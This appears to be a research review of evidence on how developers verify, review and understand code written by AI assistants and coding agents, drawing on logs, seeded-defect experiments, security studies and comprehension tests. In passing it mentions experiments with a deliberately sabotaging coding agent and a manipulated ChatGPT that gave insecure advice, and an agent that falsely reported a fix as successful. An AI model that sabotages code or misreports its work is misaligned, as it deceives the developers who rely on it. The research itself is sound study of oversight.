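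Copilot's log recorded when a suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted or rejected it, but not what the programmer was doing in between. Mozannar and colleagues therefore asked participants to watch a recording of their session immediately afterwards and label each segment with an activity, such as writing new code or verifying a suggestion. Sessions averaged 12 minutes, so participants could probably remember them fairly well.

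Programmers spent 22.4% of the average session verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 34.3% verifying or editing them. Much of the checking happened after they had accepted the code, sometimes because they wanted to see it with syntax highlighting or to let Copilot finish several lines before judging them as a whole. When programmers put off checking in this way, the log showed an average of 3.3 seconds before acceptance. Including the later checking raised the average to 15.2 seconds.

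In many cases, though perhaps not all, these programmers reviewed code that they seemed, from the log alone, to have accepted almost without looking. After accepting a suggestion without fully checking it, they went straight on to verify it 53% of the time. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. Similarly, a developer who lets a coding agent edit files without asking may still read the finished diff later, so a quick approval of an edit is poor evidence that nobody reviewed it.

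The percentages come from 2022, when Copilot's suggestions were short and programmers still wrote much of the code. When an agent writes the whole change, the developer has more code to check and less to type, so checking may no longer take about a third of the time.

Researchers can also label recordings themselves instead of asking the participants. In a trial run by the AI evaluation organisation METR from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer over tasks with AI tools (METR, 2026). To see where the time went, the researchers labelled 128 screen recordings, totalling 143 hours, by activity, according to a passage from the original paper quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. Such labels can separate time spent on an AI tool's output from time spent on other work, and they don't depend on the developer's memory. But like tool logs, they can't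 show whether the developer was reading the code on the screen.

METR has since found it harder to measure time. It began a larger experiment in August 2025 but considers the results unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. If a developer switches between three agents for an hour, that hour covers all three tasks, and only a much more detailed record could show how long the developer looked at the code for each. The 20% slowdown also no longer describes current tools. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026, though it has only weak evidence of how much more, according to a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026).

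### How much agent-written code people keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest set of logs from coding agents. It covers sessions from public GitHub repositories whose developers had chosen to log their work with agents, and includes the developers' prompts, the agents' actions and the code that ended up in a commit. The researchers first released the data in April 2026, and by September it had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories.

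In the September data, 59.4% of the lines that agents produced reached a commit. Developers deleted about 30%, and either they or the agent rewrote most of the rest. The researchers checked 100 of the deletions by hand and found that in 92 cases the code did not come back in any form.

Deleting code does not show that a developer read it. The developer may have studied it first, but may also have run the program and seen it fail, or changed their mind about the feature. Keeping code is just as ambiguous. In 41% of sessions the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. Developers kept 65% of the agent's output in these sessions, compared with 56% when they and the agent both contributed code. The researchers say the agent's work may have been better suited to the task, or the developers may have scrutinised it less.

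An automated security scan flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, against 0.15 in commits with mixed authorship and 0.12 in commits written entirely by people. This gives some reason to suspect that developers review vibe-coded commits less closely. But they may also choose vibe coding for different kinds of project, such as quick prototypes, and the scan can't separate the two explanations.

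The prompts from Claude Code sessions show that developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns, and vibe coders objected about as often as anyone else. But many objections don't require reading any code. In one example, the agent reported a successful fix and the developer replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken.

Some developers step in before there is any code to read. Agents can present a plan before they start work. Presenting a plan made up only 0.1% of the agents' logged actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Developers who redirect an agent at that point have evidently paid some attention to the plan. A study of only how they treat the finished diff would miss this.

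The share of code that survives is uncertain for other reasons. The logging tool doesn't publish sessions whose output the developer abandons entirely, which probably makes agents look more successful than they are. About 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the tool. The share of code that survived was 44.3% in the April release, but the data then came from about 200 repositories and relied more heavily on Claude Code, so the increase may reflect a different mix of users and tools rather than better code or more lenient developers. Baumann and colleagues also say that their efficiency measures don't account for the time people spend reading and reviewing the agent's output.

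### The missing record of time per line

No published log appears to show how long developers spend on each changed line of an agent's diff, or how often they accept a diff without opening it. Data on unopened diffs would be easier to collect, because a review tool could record which files a person opened before approving, without a camera. These records would help identify some approvals given without reading the code, although a developer might have read it earlier in another program.

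The closest thing to a line-by-line record of reading is a prototype described in *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026). It uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which lines of code a developer looks at and for how long. It stores that history with the text that was on the screen, so researchers can replay it even after the files have changed. It also covers conversations with an AI assistant. In principle, it could run during everyday work and show which parts of an agent's change a developer had never looked at.

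Albarazi and colleagues have not yet reported results from any participants. Their published example uses mouse movements instead of gaze, and they have not yet established whether a webcam can identify the right line when someone reads naturally. Even if it can, they caution that the visits it records would "estimate exposure, not fixations or understanding".

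## Experiments on the defects and security flaws that reviewers miss

Researchers seed code with defects so that they know which faults are there and can check whether reviewers find them. Eye trackers and tool logs can show how long a reviewer spent on a piece of code, but not whether the reviewer found a fault in it.

### How a detection experiment works

The online shop's voucher function warns that a voucher has expired but deducts the discount anyway, because a `return` is missing. A researcher could give half of a group of reviewers the version with this seeded defect and the other half a corrected version as a clean control, then ask everyone whether the function is ready to merge.

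A reviewer scores a hit by objecting to the missing `return` in the faulty version. An objection to something else, such as a variable's name, doesn't count. A reviewer who objects to the corrected (clean) version raises a false alarm. The hit rate (H) is the share of faulty versions on which reviewers score a hit, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of clean versions they object to. If reviewers catch 40% of the faults, their miss rate is 60%. The clean versions matter because a reviewer could get a perfect hit rate by objecting to everything.

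Reviewers also have to find the fault without being told that there is one. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in AI-generated code for 917 students, but the software showed the students which tests failed, so the experiment measured how students repair a known fault, not how often they overlook one. Researchers also plant changes in code to test how well people understand it.

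Experimenters plant faults in code partly because real ones are too rare to measure detection reliably. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example about testing automated graders that applies equally to people. If 20 of 1,000 items are defective, a representative sample of 100 contains two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Experiments therefore tend to contain far more faulty code than reviewers see at work, which may make participants unusually suspicious.

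### Telling good code from bad, and being willing to object

A reviewer who objects more readily will catch more faults but also reject more good code. Signal-detection theory separates this willingness to object from the ability to tell faulty code from clean code. It assumes that each change looks wrong to the reviewer to some degree, and that the reviewer objects when that degree passes a threshold. Faulty changes look worse on average, but some clean ones look bad and some faulty ones look fine.

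*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the two standard formulas:

```
d' = z(H) - z(F)
c  = -(z(H) + z(F)) / 2
```

z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the average of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average impressions that faulty and clean changes make. If d' is zero, reviewers can't tell faulty changes from clean ones. The criterion, c, describes where the threshold for objecting lies. A positive c means reviewers are reluctant to object.

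Suppose a team's reviewers object to 40% of faulty changes and 10% of clean ones, and a year later both figures have fallen. The last row of the table shows what would have happened if only the figure for faulty changes had fallen.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40% | 10% | −0.25 | −1.28 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Second year | 25% | 5% | −0.67 | −1.64 | 0.97 | 1.16 |
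| Second year, false alarms unchanged | 25% | 10% | −0.67 | −1.28 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

In the second year the miss rate rises from 60% to 75%, but d' barely changes. The reviewers can still tell good code from bad about as well as before, and they flag less of everything. In the last row the miss rate is also 75%, but d' has dropped to 0.61, so the reviewers have become worse at telling good code from bad. A study without clean controls couldn't distinguish these two cases, because it would report a 75% miss rate in both.

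If reviewers have become reluctant to object, a team that wants to improve its reviews may only need to encourage them to speak up. Reviewers who can no longer tell good code from bad probably need more time, more knowledge or better tools.

The formulas assume that impressions of faulty and clean changes are equally spread out, and they don't work for rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. One way to avoid infinite values is to add 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials, so that zero false alarms on ten clean changes counts as 0.5 out of 11, or 4.5%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applied this correction to people guessing which teammates were AI.

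The formulas also apply only when reviewers give a yes-or-no judgement on each item in a fixed set. In an ordinary code review, people can comment on any line as often as they like, so there is no obvious total from which to calculate a false-alarm rate.

### Judging an AI's assertions

Kaufman and Murali (2026) measured both rates in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a rule. Some researchers have suggested that developers could review a few assertions instead of reading all the code an AI writes. This would work only if developers can tell good assertions from bad ones.

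The experiment had 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. Each saw ten short functions, each with a description of what the function does and an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The programmers judged whether each assertion described its function correctly. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect assertions.

The programmers recognised 49.0% of the wrong assertions and mistakenly rejected 26.1% of the correct ones. If they had been guessing, they would have rejected about half of the correct assertions too. These rates give a d' of about 0.62 and a c of about 0.33, which means the programmers had some ability to tell right from wrong, though not much, and leaned towards acceptance.

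One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returned [1], but the faulty assertion expected [1, 1] and would have raised an error. Only 10% of the people who saw that assertion noticed the mistake. For another function, 82% spotted the wrong assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. Each assertion received roughly 14 judgements, so these extreme percentages are uncertain, but the overall rates clearly depend a good deal on which examples the researchers chose.

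Programmers who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 97. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so these ratings would not help decide which judgements to check again.

Reviewing a diff involves reading much more than a single assertion, and doing more than comparing one line with a description. The age of the models matters less here than in most AI research, because Kaufman and Murali chose one correct and one incorrect assertion for each function, so the models' error rates don't affect the result. But newer models' mistakes may be harder or easier to see.

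### Security flaws in code written with AI

Security flaws are easy to overlook because the code often works until somebody attacks it. The most relevant evidence on coding agents is *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a small observational study of 14 professional developers working with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The developers chose between adding a way for users to update their profiles, setting up a new project, and fixing a bug that mixed up users' uploaded files. The instructions didn't mention security.

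Twelve of the 14 developers caught no security problem beyond what the task described. One of the other two noticed that the agent's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and the agent pointed out a risk of attacks that overload the server. So perhaps only one of the 14 found a flaw by inspecting the code.

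The researchers had interviewed all the participants about security just before the tasks, which should have made them more alert. But one participant who was satisfied with the result said they wouldn't have been satisfied with it in their actual job. The flaws also arose naturally and varied between sessions, and nobody did the same tasks without AI, so the study can't show whether the agent made developers less watchful.

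In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one to do with Copilot and, for comparison, one without. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to access a Gmail inbox with the user's permission. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security.

None of the solutions that the researchers assessed was fully secure. For example, every solution to the first task failed to check that the server's certificate matched the server's name, which could let an attacker impersonate the server. After each task, the developers said whether they believed they had solved it securely. After using Copilot, 41 of 44 (93%) failed to identify their solution as insecure, compared with 36 of 44 (82%) after working without it. The difference was not statistically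 significant, and some of it may reflect unfinished work, since fewer than half of the Gmail task solutions written without Copilot worked.

None of the solutions were secure, so it is impossible to measure how often these developers would have flagged secure code as insecure. They may have been unable to see the flaws, or they may have judged their own work too generously. They were checking code they had just produced, as developers who direct an agent do. A colleague reviewing the code independently might do better.

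Some experiments plant flaws in the AI's advice. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task, and most conditions involved a manipulated version of ChatGPT. According to Bappy and colleagues' summary, developers often trusted insecure suggestions such as MD5, an outdated way to scramble passwords, and failed to verify the output properly. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), more than 100 developers worked for about five hours with a deliberately harmful coding agent, and 94% of them failed to detect the sabotage.

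Two experiments from 2022 helped start this line of research but reached different conclusions. Both used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Those with the AI wrote significantly less secure code than those without it and were more likely to overestimate how secure their code was. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a linked list, a basic data structure, in C. According to Mousavi and colleagues, that study found that the AI made the code work better and increased critical security bugs by at most 10%.

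Perry's results suggest a serious danger, while Sandoval's suggest a modest one. The tasks may explain much of the difference, since Perry and colleagues chose problems that required decisions about security and Sandoval and colleagues used a general programming exercise. Neither experiment isolates review, because the number of flaws in the finished code depends on both how many the model introduced and how many the person caught. Both experiments also used Codex, so their flaw rates don't apply to the agents of 2026.

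### How many flaws reviewers miss in human-written code

Reviewers missed many flaws before AI wrote any of the code. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them experienced developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to Java code that managed employees' holidays. The change did not check what users typed in, and the researchers did not mention security at first.

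Eighty participants reviewed a version that inserted an employee's ID directly into a database command. An attacker could enter part of a command instead of an ID, an attack called SQL injection. Twenty-eight of them (35%) missed the flaw. The other 66 participants reviewed a version that accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which a user could exploit. Fifty-two of them (79%) missed the flaw. Both flaws have the same cause and a similar remedy, but textbooks commonly cover SQL injection, whereas reviewers had to work out for themselves what someone might do with a negative number.

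Braz and colleagues then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection now found it, but only seven of the 52 who had missed the negative-number flaw did. In all, 60 of the 146 participants never found the flaw they had been given. Many reviewers who first missed the SQL injection evidently knew how to recognise it but hadn't been looking for security problems. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, similarly found that explicit security instructions can lead developers who use AI assistants towards safer code.

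The warning may also have made participants more likely to object to anything suspicious. Eight participants who missed the negative-number flaw said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability. Without a clean version of the change, we can't calculate how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from a lower threshold for objecting. Everyday reviewers may also miss flaws more often than the participants did, because Braz and colleagues excluded people who skipped or skimmed the review.

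| Study | What people judged | Misses | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Murali | AI-written assertions | 51% of wrong assertions | 26% |
| Bappy and colleagues | A coding agent's work on their own task | 12 of 14 people caught no unstated flaw | Not measured |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Their own solutions, written with Copilot | 41 of 44 did not call the solution insecure | Not measurable |
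| Braz and colleagues | Human-written code with SQL injection | 28 of 80 people | Not measured |
| Braz and colleagues | Human-written code that accepted negative numbers | 52 of 66 people | Not measured |

The third column doesn't show that people miss more in AI-written code than in human-written code, because the choice of flaw alone could account for most of the differences between studies. Two flaws in nearly identical human-written code had miss rates of 35% and 79%.

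### The same faults with and without an AI label

A fairer comparison keeps the code the same and changes only what reviewers believe about its origin. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues did this with 447 software engineers at Microsoft in late 2025 (*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, 2026). Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code. The descriptions said that the author had used AI to help generate two of them and no AI for the other two. Three of the four pieces contained seeded bugs, eight in all.

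The AI label made no detectable difference to how engineers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left. Engineers did rate the same code as worse when a junior engineer had supposedly written it, so the ratings were sensitive enough to show other biases. Some participants may have overlooked the AI label, though. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 with the label mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 without it.

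This experiment had seeded bugs, a piece of code without any, and a large sample, but Butler and colleagues do not report how many of the bugs participants found. Khojah and colleagues do not report this for their eye-tracking experiment either. The number of comments is a poor substitute because it combines correctly identified bugs, false alarms and remarks about style. It also depends on the experiment's rules, which changed partway through. Some participants left no comments even on buggy code, so the researchers required later participants to leave at least one.

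The participants were also a special group, since almost 98% of them used AI to write code. The label described a person who had some help from AI, not an agent that wrote the whole change.

According to Butler and colleagues, an experiment by Huang and colleagues, from before the era of large language models, found that software engineers rejected patches labelled as machine-made more often than those labelled as human-made. More rejections don't necessarily mean that the engineers got better at telling good patches from bad, because the label may have made them stricter with both.

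### Leaked credentials in real pull requests

Researchers can also look for flaws that reached real projects and check whether anyone objected. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) searched 4,022 agent-authored pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of such requests on GitHub. They used two language models to check the lines added to risky files, such as configuration files and scripts, for passwords, access keys and other security problems. The researchers identified 74 genuine credentials exposed in the code.

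Neither a person nor an automated review tool raised a warning for 60 of the 74 (81.1%). According to a chart in the study, all 14 warnings came from automated tools, including Copilot and the leaked-credential scanner GitGuardian, and none from human reviewers.

Humans may still have noticed some of these leaks. The same chart labels the 60 cases "silently removed", which suggests that somebody may have deleted at least some of the credentials without leaving a comment. A developer who did this reviewed the code well, but would look in these figures like someone who missed the leak. The count may also be too low, because the language models found only about 78% of the security problems in a sample that people had checked by hand.

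People had introduced 67.6% of the genuine credentials, even though agents authored all of these pull requests. A reviewer who checked only the agent's lines would have missed most of the leaks. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) also found probable hardcoded credentials less often in agents' pull requests (0.9%) than in people's (2.2%), although the rate for Claude Code was 3.3%.

### Comparisons nobody appears to have made

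No published experiment appears to have compared how the same reviewers judge changes by a current coding agent and comparable changes by people, with both sets including some changes with known faults and some without faults. It is therefore unknown whether reviewers miss more faults in an agent's code or are simply more or less willing to object to it.

Such an experiment would need to vary the real author and the stated author separately. If agents' mistakes are harder to see, d' should be lower for agent-written code, however it is labelled. If reviewers trust agents too readily, c should be higher for code labelled as an agent's, even when a person wrote it. Comparing honestly labelled agent code with honestly labelled human code would mix the two effects.

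Choosing the faults is also difficult. Planting the same bugs in agent-written and human-written code makes the comparison fair, but the bugs may not resemble the mistakes that agents make. Using agents' real mistakes would be more realistic, but researchers would then have to show that the faults in the human-written code were equally serious and equally easy to spot.

No experiment appears to have compared the share of faults missed by the developer who directed an agent with the share missed by a colleague who sees only the pull request. Many teams rely on both reviews, and how much the second adds depends on whether the colleague catches faults that the developer missed.

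## Experiments on how well developers understand code an agent wrote

Several research groups have tested how well developers understand code that an AI tool wrote for them. They had participants produce code with the tool and then find faults in it, answer questions about it, extend it or explain it. The tools ranged from chat assistants to agents that edit files, and many participants were students.

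### Finding faults in familiar and unfamiliar code

The experiment by Oertel and colleagues comes closest to code review. Its 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each was given three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. They solved one task by hand and another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. Both solutions had to pass the researchers' tests. Participants did not know that their understanding would be tested afterward, so they had no special reason to study the code.

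The experimenter then planted four small faults, called mutations, in each solution a participant had produced. A mutation might be a number that was off by one or a reversed condition. The third task came with a ready-made solution containing five mutations, so that people couldn't stop once they had found an expected number. Participants searched each piece of code with only the task description to help them.

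| | Written by hand | Produced with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marks that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Seconds per mutation found (model estimate) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

Participants were 20% faster on their handwritten code than on their AI-assisted code. They also found 11% more mutations in their handwritten code (124 out of 140, compared with 112), or about one more for every three participants.

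Oertel and colleagues tested those two differences only in combination, as the seconds each person took per mutation found. This was about 22% lower for handwritten code than for AI-assisted code (p = 0.043). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 38%, so the true gap could be very small. The difference between AI-assisted and unseen code was much clearer, with people taking 52% less time per mutation in the AI-assisted code (p < 0.001). Prompting the assistant and checking its answers evidently taught people a lot about the code, though probably less than writing it would have.

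Participants had partly learned the text of the code itself. They said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the mutations they found in handwritten code and 34% of those in AI-assisted code. Such memory is less useful in an ordinary review, because an agent's mistake is usually in the diff from the start, whereas these participants had already seen a correct version.

Participants also produced a solution faster with the assistant, in about 14 and a half minutes compared with nearly 25 without it. The time saved was far more than the extra 30 seconds they later spent looking for faults. They don't seem to have used it for checking, since the screen recordings show no obvious difference in how they verified the two solutions.

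In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Oertel and colleagues examined whether the way participants used the assistant was related to how quickly they found faults. They measured reliance as the share of final code lines that came from the assistant, and low engagement as the share of the task description that participants copied into their prompts. Participants who scored higher on either measure found faults more slowly, and those who scored high on both were slower than the two separate effects would suggest (p = 0.002). Participants who rated themselves as more proficient with language models were also slower. These results don't prove that pasting causes poor understanding, because people who care less about a task may both paste more and search less carefully.

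Each task involved a single method, and the assistant was a chat model that could not edit files. Developers who use an agent may handle the code even less. Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model could worsen understanding, because developers would have fewer errors to correct and so less contact with the code, or improve it, because the code might be closer to what they expected.

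### Agent users who barely recognised their own code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a browser game, a version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half the students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines. The experiment therefore compares having an agent write the code with writing most of it oneself. It had no group without AI.

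Afterwards, the students answered 12 questions that a language model had tailored to their own code. They could see only the code snippets in the questions.

| Question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

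The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. Guessing between two snippets would give 50%, so agent users hardly recognised their own code. But a reviewer with the diff open doesn't need to remember the code. The result on the code's purpose is more worrying for review, because agent users had the snippet in front of them and still did worse. The two groups did about equally well on questions about the effects of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code.

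Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by typing the next prompt. These groups had only seven and six members, and the first had also done better on a quiz about web programming beforehand. Even the first group averaged less than the chatbot users. Students who copied the task's requirements into their prompts also scored lower than those who rephrased them in programming terms (65% against 74%), much as in Oertel's experiment. Novices using the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well.

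### Why the extension result reverses

The students then had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way to win. This time everyone used the chatbot. After an adjustment for background knowledge, the former agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.71). But among students whose first versions had been equally accurate, the former agent users did worse.

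The reversal happens because the agent had two opposite effects. It left students with a more complete game, which is easier to extend. A chatbot user whose game could not yet detect a win, for example, would struggle to add another way of winning. The agent also left students with a weaker understanding of the code. In the statistical model that Balepur and colleagues fitted, the contributions in percentage points are roughly:

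```
better starting code      +18
weaker understanding      -20
everything else            +6
total                      +4
```

Comparing only students with equally good starting code removes the 18 points and leaves the agent users about 14 points behind.

That adjusted comparison is weaker evidence than the quiz because the researchers could randomly assign the tools but not the quality of the first version. Chatbot users with an excellent game had to write most of it themselves, so they were probably more able or more determined than agent users with an equally good one. The background quiz corrects for only some of this difference. In practice, developers who use an agent get both better code and a weaker understanding of it, and in this experiment the two effects roughly offset each other.

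### Smaller gaps and null results

In one experiment, people scored modestly lower on questions about their code when they had used AI, though they could look at the code while answering. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues gave 69 people, including 14 professional developers, one programming task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI. A language model then wrote questions about each person's code, and the researchers removed the trivial and meaningless ones. The median score was 87.5% with AI and 100% without, a difference of one question out of the roughly eight people answered per task. People also completed much more of the task with AI (a median of 84 points out of 100, against 35), so some of the gap may reflect having more code to understand.

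Two small experiments with existing codebases found no overall difference in understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first without Copilot and then with it. Their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. They scored 48% on questions about the codebase with Copilot and 52% without it (p = 0.59).

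With so few people, this null result can't rule out a substantial harm or benefit. The fixed order also makes it harder to interpret, because the students already knew the application when they got Copilot. That familiarity should have raised their second score, but it didn't. Students who understood more went back to look at code after writing it more often than those who understood less (10.8 times against 2.3). Those who understood less spent about three times as large a share of their session reading Copilot's responses. Looking back may build understanding, or people who already understand the code may find it easier to check.

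In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave 21 students a larger application and asked them to add user registration, with or without ChatGPT. The students then sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered questions about it. Average scores were 0.59 out of 1 with AI and 0.62 without. Next, the students had to add a login feature without any outside help. Only three succeeded, one who had used AI earlier and two who had not.

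Alakmeh and colleagues argue that these averages hide large differences between developers. They sorted participants into three types by how much they relied on AI to understand the system, plan the change and carry it out. The eight "AI-steered" developers averaged 0.36 on comprehension, about half the score of the others, and none finished the login task. But the researchers used the comprehension results when they defined the types, so the AI-steered developers' low scores partly reflect how the group was defined. Three of the eight weren't allowed to use AI in the experiment. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the differences between the types, though those differences may well be real.

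### Learning a tool while delegating the work

Developers also need general programming knowledge to judge an agent's code, and they may learn less of it when they delegate. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library, new to all of them, for running several operations at once. Half had an AI chat assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010), and the assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

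Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says the trial examined whether AI made developers less likely to understand code they had just written. But everyone answered the same quiz questions about Trio, so the quiz measured knowledge of the library rather than of each person's own program. The two groups' scores differed most on debugging questions and least on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think people without the assistant got better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

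Four people who delegated all the code averaged 39%. Two others who had the assistant generate code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%. The groups are far too small to settle anything, but the results suggest that what a developer does after receiving the code may matter as much as who wrote it.

### Explanations checked against the committed code

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao and colleagues studied ten developers who used Copilot as an agent on an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines in March 2026. For each of the first two tasks, a developer could earn up to three points for explaining how the work had gone and up to four for explaining the solution, for a total of 14. Three language models graded the answers by majority vote, checking each explanation of a solution against the code the developer had committed rather than a general description of the feature.

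One developer passed 112 of 136 tests but couldn't explain the solution and scored zero for understanding. "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files," this person said. Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10 points for understanding. Of the other eight, four were above the middle of the group on both tests passed and understanding, and four were below it on both.

The four who did well on both had source code open for 1.5% of their sessions. They spent about a quarter of the time watching the agent work, and they inspected the running application more than anyone else. They may have learned what they needed from the agent's steps, including its edits. Watching would also have helped them describe how the work had gone, which accounts for six of the 14 points. With ten people, this evidence is only suggestive.

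### What the measures have in common

| Experiment | People | Test of understanding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 | Find planted faults | 80% found in AI-assisted code, 88.5% in handwritten |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | Questions about own code, without access to it | Agent users worse on three of four types |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | Extend own code | No clear overall difference |
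| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | 69 | Questions about own code, in view | Median 87.5% with AI, 100% without |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Quiz on a new library | 50% with AI, 67% without |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | Quiz on an existing codebase | 48% with AI, 52% without; not significant |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 | Sketch and quiz on an existing codebase | 0.59 with AI, 0.62 without |
| Qiao and colleagues | 10 | Explain own committed change | No group without AI |

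These tests require different knowledge. For example, the online shop's voucher function warns about an expired voucher but still deducts the discount, because a `return` is missing. A developer who had forgotten every line could still find the bug by tracing the code. Another could correctly explain that the function applies vouchers but miss the bug. A third could add a limit of one voucher per order without looking at the expiry check.

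In the table's experiments, the gap was widest when developers had to recognise their own code from memory, which reviewers rarely have to do. It was much smaller when they had to find faults, the task most like review. The quiz scores therefore don't show that developers who delegate can no longer review the code they get.

The evidence is stronger that working code is a poor indicator of whether its developer understands it. Balepur's agent users made more accurate games but understood the code less well, and one of the ten Copilot users passed 112 tests with no understanding at all. A team can't infer from passing tests and an approval that anyone understood the change. The lack of understanding may cause no problems until somebody has to debug or change the code.

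### Comprehension debt and its rival definitions

People call this problem debt because its effects are delayed. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992 to describe how shipping immature code quickly slows development later. The terms "comprehension debt" and "cognitive debt" apply it to the understanding of code, but researchers disagree about what the debt consists of and who carries it.

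Oertel and colleagues quote a definition by Tavantzis and colleagues that is close to the idea of a gap between actual and needed understanding. That definition covers individuals and teams, and both current and future work, but Oertel and colleagues narrow it to one person and one task. Alakmeh and colleagues instead compare what developers understand with what they can produce using AI. A developer who generates a throwaway script without reading it is in debt under this definition, but not under the one by Tavantzis and colleagues if nobody will ever need to understand the script.

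Other researchers apply the idea of debt to a team or organisation. According to Oertel and colleagues, Margaret-Anne Storey uses "cognitive debt" for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system, and a focus group run by van Heesch and colleagues saw it as the risk an organisation takes when it accepts responsibility for parts of a system it doesn't fully understand. If the developer who merged the voucher function doesn't understand it but a colleague does, the developer has a debt even though the team may not.

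A third usage concerns people's abilities rather than any particular code. Kosmyna and colleagues used "cognitive debt" to describe weaker mental engagement among people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a cycle in which repeated delegation weakens students' skills, which leads them to delegate more.

The experiments are more relevant to some of these ideas than to others. Oertel, Balepur and Martin-Lopez and their colleagues measured what individuals knew about particular code, while Shen and Tamkin measured a skill. All the experiments tested people within a single session, so they can't show whether debt builds up over months. None measured what a team knows collectively.

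### Reviewing a colleague's agent-authored change

In nearly all these experiments, people were tested on code they had produced themselves. None reviewed a colleague's pull request written by an agent. Oertel's experiment came closest by giving participants code they hadn't seen before, which came from an open-source library for one task and from a language model for the other two. Participants found two-thirds of the faults in this code, took about twice as long per fault as they did with their own AI-assisted code, and more often marked correct code as faulty.

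This suggests that the developer who directed the agent starts with an advantage over a colleague who sees only the pull request. Knowledge of the surrounding system hardly mattered for single methods, but in a real team it may let the colleague make up the difference.

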